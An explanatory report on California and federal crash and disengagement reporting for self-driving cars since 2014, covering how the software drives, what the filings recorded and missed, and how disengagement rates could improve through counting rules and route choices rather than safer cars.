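# Self-driving incident reports since 2014: what they recorded, what they missed, and lessons for deploying robots

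## How self-driving cars are tested and who must report what

A self-driving car is driven by hardware and software instead of a person. A few companies now run such cars as taxis in American cities with nobody at the wheel, and more are still testing theirs. California, the centre of this activity, has required companies that test these cars there to report crashes and human takeovers since 2014. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports nationwide since 2021. These filings are the main public record of how the cars fail.

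### How the software drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions. Most designs split the work into three parts. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and usually lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of what surrounds the car, such as vans, cyclists, kerbs and red lights, with the position of each and the speed of anything that moves. Prediction estimates where each road user will go in the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning scores the paths the car could take for collision risk, legality and comfort, and sends the best one to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second.

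Engineers now build most of perception by training neural networks on very large numbers of labelled examples instead of writing the code by hand. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels. Prediction is now mostly learned too, but planning varies more. Some companies train a network to propose a path and add hand-written checks, while others train a single network to go from camera images to a path. Every design still uses ordinary code for jobs such as matching the car's position to a map or checking that its computers are working.

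Programmers know roughly which situations a hand-written rule covers, but they have no such list for a trained network. Its behaviour in a scene unlike its training examples depends on internal numbers that nobody chose individually, and it still returns an answer, sometimes with high confidence. A network trained on thousands of roadworks may misread a closure marked by a truck parked at an angle and three cones lying on their sides. If the perception software misses the closure, the planning software will choose a path into it. Designers can test every hazard they think of, on closed tracks and in simulation, without ever thinking of that one. This is a large part of why companies want to drive on public roads and why regulators want reports of what happens there.

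### Levels, drivers and remote staff

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation, and Level 1 helps with either steering or speed. Level 2 driver assistance, which millions of privately owned cars have, controls both, but a human must supervise at all times. From Level 3 up, the system does the whole driving task, so NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* treats only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS). A Level 3 system can still ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over as long as the car stays within its stated conditions, and Level 5 would have no such limits.

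Those conditions make up the operational design domain, the roads, places, speeds and weather for which the makers designed the system. In California they appear on the permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) allows Mercedes-Benz to offer its Level 3 system in daytime at up to 40 mph, on freeways around four metropolitan areas and on two long interstates, but not in heavy fog or on flooded highways. AutoMo, which is testing without drivers, may run at any hour in parts of San Francisco but only between 9 am and 9 pm in Sunnyvale.

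Suppose a water main bursts on a San Francisco street in light rain, and a crew closes one lane with cones. The street, the weather and the speed limit all fall within the operational design domain of the self-driving cars nearby. A commuter arrives using Level 2 driver assistance, which requires her to watch the road, and she steers round the cones herself. A test car follows with a safety driver, a trained person who supervises the automated driving system (ADS) and can take over. The car edges towards the wrong side of the cones, and he grabs the wheel. This is a disengagement, a switch to human driving because the technology failed or safe operation required it.

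A robotaxi in driverless operation has no human driver on board, though it may carry passengers. If it stops, a remote assistant can look through its cameras and advise it, for example, that the oncoming lane is free. This is called remote assistance, and the car still does the driving. If the advice doesn't help, some companies can have a distant employee control the steering and speed directly, which is called remote driving. Otherwise, someone has to travel to the car and move it. If a driverless car stops in a live lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it, the stop counts as an immobilization.

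### Learning from deployment

Companies and regulators both hope to learn from events like these. After someone notices and records an event, engineers or regulators find a cause. The company then changes the software, or the regulator changes the company's permission to operate, and the process repeats once the fleet is back on the road.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how regulators responded after a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV withdrew the company's permit, and NHTSA opened an investigation, which found that the ADS had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the impact. A diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for a sign that the car's estimate of its position was wrong. The fault was in ordinary arithmetic,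 not in anything the system had learned from data. Pony.ai corrected the code, and a recall covered the three affected vehicles. By late 2022 the company had a permit again, this time with a safety driver required.

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, from California's freeways. Two incidents led to the order, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a Waymo on Highway 280 had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, its second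 freeway halt in California that year. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, in effect going back a stage from driverless operation to a safety driver for that type of road.

Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incident involved no collision and no injury, which also means that it did not meet the basic condition for a federal crash report. Pony.ai's car left physical evidence in the form of a damaged traffic sign, but a car that drives into a closed lane and out again may leave nothing except its own data. A widely shared video of the Highway 280 incident came from another motorist. Driverless operation makes such incidents harder to notice because it removes the safety driver, the person best placed to say that something has just gone wrong. It also raises the stakes because cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake, as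 the three at Burlingame did.

### Who must report what

California's legislature authorised testing in 2012. The DMV's rules for testing with a safety driver took effect on September 16, 2014, and its rules for driverless testing and public use followed on April 2, 2018, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. The state issues testing permits for trials, with or without a safety driver, and deployment permits for public use. For years the DMV's reporting duties applied only to testing permits, which strongly affected what was recorded.

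| Regime | Start date | Who reports | What triggers a report | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California crash reports | September 2014; extended to deployment in April 2026 | Holders of testing permits, until the 2026 extension | A collision involving a test vehicle, due within 10 days under the older rules | Collision reports |
| California disengagement reports | 2014; abolished April 2026 | Holders of testing permits | A disengagement on a public road, reported once a year | Annual reports with test miles and the circumstances of each disengagement |
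| Federal Standing General Order | June 2021; current version since June 16, 2025 | Companies that the order names | A crash above a set severity, with an ADS or Level 2 system in use within 30 seconds of it | Monthly data files, with some fields open to redaction and no mileage |
| California rules of April 2026 | April 28, 2026, with some duties phased in | Holders of testing and deployment permits | Crashes, immobilizations and system failures; hard braking during testing; miles travelled | Collision reports, plus the forms for each category |

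Under California's older rules, a company with a deployment permit did not have to give the DMV crash data or disengagement reports, although the California State Assembly notes that the department received crash data anyway. Disengagement reports also excluded testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states. The DMV said in its last release on these reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), that it had not designed them for comparing companies.

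The federal order closed part of that gap, since it applies whatever state permit a car has. In a letter to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, called it the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles (IIHS, 2026). The order may not be permanent. NHTSA has amended it three times and, in a May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, sought approval for three more years of data collection. California now requires companies to send the state their crash reports in the federal format, and to keep doing so even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

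Before the April 2026 rules, California set no fixed number of test miles between one kind of permit and the next. Now a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a requirement of 50,000 miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, along with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The department can also now restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it operates in. Under the older rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The freeway order against Waymo is one of these newer restrictions.

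Heavy trucks became eligible at the same time. Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck testing permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies, and the new rules do not change its separate requirements (Inside Global Tech).

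### The scale in late 2026

Twenty-six companies held California permits to test with a safety driver in autumn 2026, down from a peak of 58. Six could test without a safety driver, and four held deployment permits: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025, and 4.192 million of those miles were driverless.

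Commercial driving overtook testing long ago. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, about 150 million of them in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it alone would match California's annual test miles in little more than two weeks. Waymo now operates in 15 cities with roughly 4,000 cars, and may have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to plans reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Waymo calls its driverless miles "rider-only", which can mislead because nearly half of the miles in that state data had no passenger either.

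Reported crashes have increased as fleets have grown. In an NHTSA analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Nearly all involved light vehicles, and the share of those vehicles with no safety driver rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. The California State Assembly lists 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, though the two counts may treat duplicate filings differently. It also lists 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, 183 of them minor, and two deaths. The rise in the total does not show that the cars are getting worse, because the federal order does not require companies to report how far they drive. Its files therefore contain no measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which a crash could have happened.

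A crash report also doesn't necessarily describe a failure of the ADS. In about 60% of the crashes that Wiacek analysed with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still, and often another driver had run into it, though the vehicle may have stopped in the wrong place. Conversely, a failure that causes no crash can go unreported. Nobody crashed at the burst water main, so the federal order required no report. Under California's older rules, the safety driver's takeover belonged in an annual report, but the robotaxi, if it ran under a deployment permit, could block the lane for an hour without a report to the DMV. Since April 2026, the robotaxi's immobilization has been reportable, and the takeover is reportable only if a system failure prompted it.

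The record therefore depends partly on what the cars did and partly on the rules about what to write down. This report covers which failures were recorded, which were missed, and why. Anyone who wants to release general-purpose robots into homes and workplaces in stages will face the same questions, and may have no police reports, odometer readings or footage from passing motorists to help answer them.

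## What California's disengagement reports recorded

After the safety driver took over at the burst water main, the company testing the car made most of the decisions that determined whether the public would learn about the takeover.

### From the road to the filing

California's rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counted a switch out of automated driving as a disengagement "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". It counted a takeover by the safety driver only "when the safe operation of the vehicle requires" it. For a car in driverless operation, it counted a deactivation of the system if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

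The company had some discretion in applying each of these phrases. Its engineers choose what the software checks and how large an anomaly must be before the car hands over control. In its filing for the year to November 2016, Waymo (2016) listed its main triggers as a lost connection between the primary and backup systems, odd readings of acceleration or position, and anomalies in the monitoring of functions such as steering and braking. The software also handed over control on many other occasions, which Waymo did not count as failures. A neural network that misread the cones with high confidence would probably not set off any of the listed triggers.

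The word "requires" was harder to apply because, once the driver had taken the wheel, nobody could observe what the car would have done otherwise. Waymo trained its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, and they also took over for reasons such as a smoother ride. The car recorded the circumstances leading up to each takeover. Engineers could then replay them in a simulator, which predicted what the car and the people around it would have done if the driver had not taken over, and run thousands of variations with slightly different timings, speeds and angles. Waymo's cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, but the company reported 124 disengagements.

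When the DMV adopted the definition, it explained that it did not want reports of "each common or routine disengagement". A decade later it described the same rule differently. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains why the department dropped the reports, says they covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The text of the rule does not support that reading, although some companies may have followed it in practice. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study of the 2022 and 2023 filings, found takeovers that drivers had made out of an abundance of caution. But Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a guide to safety arguments written for Britain's defence laboratory, report that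 some companies left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. One company could therefore have reported a takeover that another would have left out.

Companies also had to give a cause for each reportable event. The DMV supplied no list of causes, so each company wrote its own descriptions. Waymo's labels in 2016 included "construction zone", "perception discrepancy" and "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle", and any of the three could have applied to the water main.

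Companies had to file their reports by January 1, covering the twelve months through the end of November. The public couldn't read about a takeover that happened on December 1, 2024 until the California DMV released that year's reports on February 20, 2026, more than 14 months later. New permit holders had longer to report, because their first report covered the period up to November 30 of the year after they received the permit. A company that got its permit in January and had a takeover that month could wait almost two years before telling the DMV.

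### What the form covered

The California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020) gave each disengagement one row. The company entered the date, the vehicle identification number, whether the car could operate without a driver and whether a driver was present. It also recorded whether the system, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended automated driving, and chose one of six location types: interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility. The company described the facts in the last box. The California Code of Regulations required this description to cover matters such as weather, traffic, construction and collisions in "enough detail that a non-technical person can understand". A separate page listed each car's monthly miles in automated mode.

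The form had no field for the time of day, the speed, the street or even the city. It also had none for how serious the danger was, what would probably have happened without a takeover, the software version or the difficulty of the route. A company could include these details in the description or an attachment, but nothing on the form prompted it to.

Some companies already had part of this information. Waymo used its replays to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that in such simulations about one in five reported manual takeovers would have ended in a collision. The public table did not show which takeovers these were.

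The reports did not give the software version, so nobody outside the company could check whether an update had fixed an error. The vehicle identification number shows which car was involved, but the same car might run many versions of the software in a year. Companies had to state in their early filings how long the driver took to take control after the system signalled a failure, but the 2020 form no longer had a place for this. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated an average of 0.83 seconds across companies, and Waymo's own figure for 2016 was 0.90 seconds.

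Companies also gave a road type for each disengagement but not for their miles, so researchers could count a company's freeway disengagements but couldn't calculate its rate per freeway mile. A company that tested on quiet suburban roads could report a lower overall rate than one that tested in central San Francisco, even if its software was worse. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat this as a general problem with using compliance records to compare AI systems. They argue that even an accurate count of events may be no basis for ranking two systems, because it reflects both how each system behaves and the conditions its developer chose.

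### Who did not have to file

The reports left out testing in simulation, on private roads or in other states, and they also left out Level 2 driver assistance. A company testing a Level 2 system in San Francisco did not have to file a report, even if a human corrected the system all day.

The exemption for deployment permits mattered most, and increasingly so each year. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Once a fleet was good enough to carry the public, its ordinary service no longer appeared in the reports. They then covered only newcomers and software still under test, so the later tables are a poor guide to how the most widely used robotaxis failed. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have required companies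 to report disengagements during both testing and deployment from July 31, 2025, but the exemption was still in place when the DMV published its last reports.

The rule covered driverless test cars, but on a plain reading it did not require companies to report advice from remote assistants. When an assistant advises a car stuck behind a delivery van, the system keeps driving and nobody deactivates it, so the advice doesn't count as a disengagement, however often the car needs help.

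### Sorting the causes

Researchers had to clean the filings before they could count disengagements, because in the early years each company used its own format, often a scanned document. In *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) converted the 2014–2019 disengagements by hand into a public dataset and called such processing cumbersome and time-consuming.

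Repetitive entries damaged the data more than the formats did. Khan and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Boggs and colleagues, which started with 159,840 disengagements over 3.67 million miles between September 2014 and November 2018. Boggs and colleagues removed about 147,000 entries from two companies that had written "operator takeover" for every human intervention. They also removed planned tests, events in parking facilities, events outside the operational design domain, and entries whose cause or initiator they couldn't determine. That left 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of the original total.

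Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, tried to automate the work. They used character recognition to read the scanned filings from 2014 to 2020. They dropped the repetitive records, which they identify as Apple's and Uber's, and any description shorter than five words, such as Volkswagen's "Planner not ready" from 2015. That left 14,282 reports. Three student workers marked the words that expressed a cause or an effect, and the researchers trained a language model on those labels. On a measure that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 at picking out the phrases and 0.75 when it also had to assign each cause to a category.

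Khan and colleagues used the filings for 2022 and 2023 to build a typology of 38 specific causes in seven categories and to test whether AI language models could sort the descriptions consistently. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier studies. The column for Zhang and colleagues uses the 9,511 disengagements in their breakdown of causes.

| Category | Boggs and colleagues, 2014–2018 | Zhang and colleagues, 2014–2020 | Khan and colleagues, 2022–2023 |
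|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 21% | 14% | 17% |
| Prediction of other road users | no separate category | no separate category | 24% |
| Planning | 35% | 23% | 21% |
| Control of steering and speed | 7% | 25% | 11% |
| Position and maps | no separate category | 3% | 9% |
| Hardware, software or general system fault | 26% | 10% | 17% |
| Safety driver's discomfort or caution | no separate category | 16% | no separate category |
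| Other road users, environment, other | 11% | 8% | 1% |

These columns don't reliably show a trend. The share for control differs by a factor of more than three between the first two, even though they cover overlapping years and both leave out the repetitive records. Two extra years of filings may explain some of that difference, but the researchers also defined their categories differently. For example, *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* counts 61 of Waymo's 110 disengagements in 2019 as perception problems. Its examples include incorrect predictions of what other road users would do, which Khan and colleagues would have put under prediction.

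The studies agree that the safety driver, not the system, usually ended automated driving. Drivers initiated 75% of disengagements in the sample that Boggs and colleagues used, over 80% in the one Zhang and colleagues used, and 86% in 2022 and 2023. (One later paper gives the first figure as 25%, apparently with the two groups swapped.) In the breakdown by Zhang and colleagues, drivers initiated 2,291 of the 2,362 disengagements traced to control, 998 of the 1,320 traced to perception, and 1,423 of the 2,198 traced to planning. Careful drivers will often have stepped in before the software could raise an alarm, so these figures overstate how many errors it would have missed. They still fit the tendency of trained networks to be wrong with high confidence. A company that relied on its system's own alarms would have missed much of what its drivers saw.

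The other finding relevant to learned software is that wrong predictions of other road users' behaviour or path were the most common specific cause of disengagements in 2022 and 2023, according to Khan and colleagues. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to find recurring topics in the 2023 disengagement descriptions, grouped them into eight clusters and read the largest cluster more closely. Ward found that 1,926 of that year's 6,584 disengagements involved an incorrect prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. The studies are not independent because both use the 2023 data, but together they are reasonable evidence that these systems had more trouble predicting what other road users would do than detecting them.

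That case is weaker than the numbers make it seem, because Ward's 6,584 entries contained only 312 different descriptions. Most companies wrote from their own templates. Khan and colleagues likewise found distinct descriptions in just 4% of the reports they studied. If a company with a large test fleet uses the same stock sentence about prediction in 500 entries, prediction will top the table, and outsiders can't tell whether those entries describe one defect or 500 different situations.

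A stock phrase may also name the wrong part of the software. If the car at the water main detects the cones late and steers badly as a result, the company could call this a planning error because the path was wrong, even though the problem began in perception. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point about route planning and conclude that the public data cannot identify the underlying cause, although the company's own logs could. Khan and colleagues likewise call their categories functional insufficiencies rather than root causes.

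The reports were more useful for identifying difficult scenes, when companies described them. In 2019 Mercedes-Benz named sun glare, WeRide small debris in the road, and Nullmax "too big rain". Valeo named construction zones, which also account for two of Waymo's 124 entries in 2016. The DMV's freeway order of November 2026 concerned construction zones again. An engineer at another company could add these scenes to a test programme. But Ward cites an attempt to turn the filings up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios, which found that many descriptions had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

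Khan and colleagues suggested that future reports use their typology as a template and include standard details of the road, weather, traffic and manoeuvre. A fixed list would have made the counts comparable, but engineers could not have learned from it what was unusual about a particular scene. Companies would have had to explain that in a few honest sentences for each event, and there were 6,584 events in 2023.

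### Takeovers and crashes

If disengagements were near misses, they should be related to crashes. The DMV kept the two in separate databases, as *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* describes. The disengagement form also had no field for a related collision, so researchers often began by comparing totals. Dixit and colleagues found that the number of crashes rose closely in line with the miles driven in automated mode, as one would expect of almost any vehicle.

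Other early results measure the link between disengagements and crashes less directly than they appear to. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021), Banerjee and colleagues found that 23% of crashes in 2014–2016 involved a disengagement and that 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. Their study had 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements. But 23% of 42 is about ten crashes, or 0.2% of the disengagements. The 0.8% comes from dividing all 42 crashes by all the disengagements, including crashes that no disengagement preceded. The often-repeated figure of one crash per 178 disengagements, from Favarò and colleagues, may have the same problem. Song and colleagues present it as the share of takeovers that led to a crash, but Ward gives it as an average number of disengagements per accident, which could be just a ratio of two totals.

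Song and colleagues instead started with all 233 collision reports that companies had filed by the end of 2019. They kept the 168 in which the system had been driving until the collision or until a disengagement shortly before it. They coded each narrative as a sequence of events, such as "stops", "merges left" or "disengages", and calculated how often one kind of event followed another. In 92% of the crashes, another road user ran into the automated vehicle. A disengagement appeared in 41 of the 168 crashes (24%), and in 68% of those 41 the next event was a collision.

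The 68% figure shows that many of the takeovers in this sample came at the last moment. It isn't the chance that a takeover ends in a crash, because every sequence in the sample came from a crash. We also can't tell from the sequence alone whether the driver acted too late, made no difference or made things worse, perhaps by braking sharply in front of another car.

Song and colleagues matched the 41 cases to the annual disengagement reports to find out why the drivers had taken over. They classed 19 as precautions by the driver and 16 as reactions to a reckless road user. Three followed an unwanted movement of the car, two were planned tests and one was the driver's own error. They concluded that none of the 41 resulted from faults in perception, hardware or software. That conclusion depends heavily on the companies' wording, since a fault in perception or planning is an obvious possible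 cause of an unwanted movement.

Some of the 41 disengagements were missing from the annual reports, so Song and colleagues took their causes from the collision reports. They do not say how many were missing or why. A company may have forgotten an entry, or it may have decided that the takeover was precautionary and fell outside the definition of a disengagement. It had to file a collision report either way. If the drivers had avoided those crashes, there would be no public record of the takeovers.

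## How a disengagement rate can improve without a safer car

Journalists, campaigners and the companies themselves usually reduced a year's filing to one number, the miles a fleet drove in automated mode divided by its disengagements. A company with 10,000 miles per disengagement looked ten times better than one with 1,000. Such numbers are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The result is metric gaming, in which a reported number improves without a matching improvement in safety, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

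Roughly speaking, three factors multiply to give the reported figure:

*disengagements per mile = hard situations per mile × chance of a takeover in each × share of takeovers the company counts*

Miles per disengagement is one divided by disengagements per mile. Better software lowers only the middle factor, which a less cautious safety driver also lowers. A company sets the first factor by choosing its roads and the last by interpreting the reporting rule.

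### Two fleets with identical software

In an invented example, two companies run the same software with equally careful safety drivers, and each covers 100,000 miles in a year. One tests on quiet suburban roads, where a hard situation, such as a double-parked van or a road crew, comes up once every ten miles. The other tests downtown, where hard situations come up once every mile. At both companies, drivers take over in one out of every hundred hard situations, and an estimated 5% of those takeovers, based on simulator replays, prevented a collision.

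| Fleet | Hard situations | Takeovers | Miles per disengagement, counting every takeover | Miles per disengagement, counting only predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Downtown | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |

If both companies count every takeover, the suburban fleet looks ten times better. If the downtown company then starts counting only takeovers where a collision was predicted, while the suburban company still counts them all, the downtown fleet goes from 100 miles per reported takeover to 2,000. It now looks better than the suburban fleet, which stays at 1,000, even though the software, roads and drivers haven't changed. Dividing all takeovers by the number of hard situations would show that the two systems are equal, but California never collected that number.

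*Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how surroundings can affect the rate. A self-driving electric cart delivered mail on the San Diego campus of the University of California, with the same safety driver making every intervention. It averaged 414 metres between interventions in summer 2019 and 283 metres in autumn, when students moved back in and filled the paths. The cart drove itself for only 89.9 kilometres in all, and the software or the mix of its two delivery routes may also have changed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the crowds. Still, a table of rates alone would make the system look about a third worse in autumn.

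### What a company can change besides the software

The easiest way to lower a disengagement rate without making the car safer is to read the reporting rule more narrowly. The rule covered detected failures and takeovers that safe operation required. The rate can also depend heavily on the company's own settings, as Waymo's filing for 2016 shows. Waymo reported that its rate fell 75% in a year, from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Nearly all of that drop came from failures the software detected, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Safety takeovers by drivers fell only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13. Engineers can reduce the number of detected failures by fixing faults or by making the alarms less sensitive. Waymo wrote that it set its thresholds conservatively, and the filing contains no evidence that it loosened them. But the 19% fall in safety takeovers was the better measure of whether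 the cars had improved at handling traffic.

Simulator replay lets a company decide afterward whether a takeover was necessary, but the result depends on how engineers assume other road users would have behaved. For example, a takeover near a cyclist counts as a precaution if the simulated cyclist brakes promptly, but as preventing a crash if she doesn't. A company that runs 1,000 variations of the scene may find that 30 end in a collision, and engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that makes the takeover necessary or precautionary.

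Driving on easier roads can improve the rate without making the car safer, as in the invented example. Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Cruise, complained that the reports were pushing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

A company can improve its disengagement rate by doing its rough early testing in another state, on private land or in simulation, none of which went into the reports, and bringing only its most mature software to California's streets. Driving fewer test miles in California does not improve the rate by itself, but it makes the rate fluctuate more. A fleet that drives 5,000 miles and happens to need no takeovers has a disengagement rate of zero.

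All of these choices can be honest. A new company should start on easy roads, and an engineer who replays a takeover learns more from it than one who only counts it. A company is being deceptive when it leaves out takeovers that it believes the rule covers, adjusts the simulator until awkward cases disappear, or advertises an improvement that it knows came from a new counting rule. The published rate improves either way, so an outsider who has only the rate can't tell whether the company was honest.

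### The cost of discouraging takeovers

A company's disengagement rate can also improve because its safety drivers hesitate to take over. Suppose the driver at the burst water main knows that his managers watch the monthly count. At 30 mph, his car covers 44 feet every second. If he waits one more second and the software steers around the cones, there is no disengagement to report. If it doesn't, he has to take control 44 feet closer to the work crew. Waiting therefore removes the mild cases from the record and makes the remaining ones more dangerous. The reports don't record hesitation, so they can't show how often this happened.

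Testing depends on safety drivers taking over early. The software's errors are not yet known, so a driver has to act before he is sure that something is wrong. Each early takeover also gives the engineers a scene to study. Waymo wrote in the same 2016 filing that "our objective is not to minimize disengagements" but to gather as much data as possible while driving safely. Publicly ranking companies by disengagement rate gives them a reason to minimize disengagements, and it makes the most cautious companies look worst.

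### Apple's two counting rules

Apple's first reporting period began on April 14, 2017. Ten days later, Apple (2017) wrote to the DMV to ask for a narrower definition of a disengagement, which would count a takeover only if the driver had to prevent a crash or a traffic violation. Apple wanted to exclude takeovers that its drivers had been trained to make, such as at construction zones, and software errors that did not affect safe operation. It also wanted to exclude discretionary takeovers, such as when another vehicle seemed to be approaching too quickly. Under that definition, a company would count the takeover at the water main if it let its cars attempt roadworks, but not if it told its drivers to handle them.

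In the same letter, Apple asked the DMV to drop a proposed requirement to describe what would have happened without each takeover, arguing that it called for speculation. But applying Apple's definition requires the same speculation, because someone has to judge whether a crash or violation would have followed. Apple's proposal would have kept that judgement inside the company.

The DMV kept its definition. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, quoted the old wording in its coverage of the 2018 filings and noted complaints that it was vague enough to let companies avoid reporting some events. In July 2018, Apple began reporting only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road. It explained this in a letter to the DMV, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter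 to DMV*. The figures for the first two periods below come from that letter, and those for 2019 and 2020 come from Fortune (2021).

| Period | Miles in automated mode | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |
| 2019 | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |
| 2020 | 18,805 | 130 | 145 |

Apple's rate improved more than 6,000-fold from one period to the next. Its software may have improved that summer, but not plausibly by that much. The press mostly compared the 2,005 miles with one disengagement every 1.1 miles, as in MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The 1.1-mile figure appears to divide the miles driven under both rules by a disengagement total that comes almost entirely from the old one, which makes the change look much smaller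 than it was.

Apple told the DMV openly what it had done, gave figures for both periods and called its earlier count "over-inclusive". That count was high because Apple sensibly required drivers to take over whenever the car met anything beyond its proven abilities. The policy put Apple near the bottom of the state's table. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called Apple's number "absolutely ridiculous", but also warned that different teams report different things. Uber, which also logged nearly everything, reported 70,165 interventions in 26,899 miles in 2018, a figure that the campaign group Consumer Watchdog called "whopping".

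The later rows are harder to explain. Fortune took the rise from 118 miles per disengagement to 145 as a sign that Apple's technology had improved. By the same measure, Apple's cars were 17 times worse in 2019 than in the second half of 2018, but more than 350 times better than in the earlier period. Apple may have changed its rule again, moved to harder roads or tested less mature software on far fewer miles, but the totals are not enough to tell.

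### Baidu, Waymo and Cruise

The Chinese company Baidu ranked first in the 2019 results with 18,050 miles per disengagement, followed by Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise with 12,221, according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California*. Some Chinese media treated this as a triumph over Waymo, and one site called the rate "one of the best measurements" of a company's progress, as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?*.

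Baidu's figure is based on six disengagements. Its four cars drove 108,300 miles, while Waymo's 153 cars drove 1.45 million, according to TechNode's *Baidu tops California's new self-driving report* (2020). Three more disengagements would have dropped Baidu to 12,033 miles per disengagement, behind both Waymo and Cruise. A fleet with Waymo's rate would average about eight disengagements over Baidu's distance, and would have six or fewer nearly 30% of the time by chance alone. So even if both companies had counted the same way on the same streets, the table would not have shown that Baidu's cars were better.

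A year earlier Baidu had reported one disengagement every 205 miles, so the rate improved 88-fold. Baidu attributed the improvement to a rapid expansion of its testing over three years. The California cars were a small part of that programme, which had covered more than 1.24 million miles in 13 cities, according to Chinese accounts reported by LINE Today. Baidu could have used what it learned elsewhere to improve the software in its California cars. It could also have chosen easier routes there or used a stricter definition of a disengagement. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving division, said that comparing companies by this rate was "not that meaningful".

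On the day the results came out, Waymo objected on Twitter that the measure gave no relevant insights and did not distinguish its performance from that of others, according to Reuters' *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports*. A year earlier, Waymo (2019) had published a chart of its falling rate, announced one disengagement every 11,017 miles, and said the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car performs. Waymo's point about comparisons was correct, although the timing looks convenient because it had just lost first place. It had also warned in 2016 that it was not trying to keep the number down.

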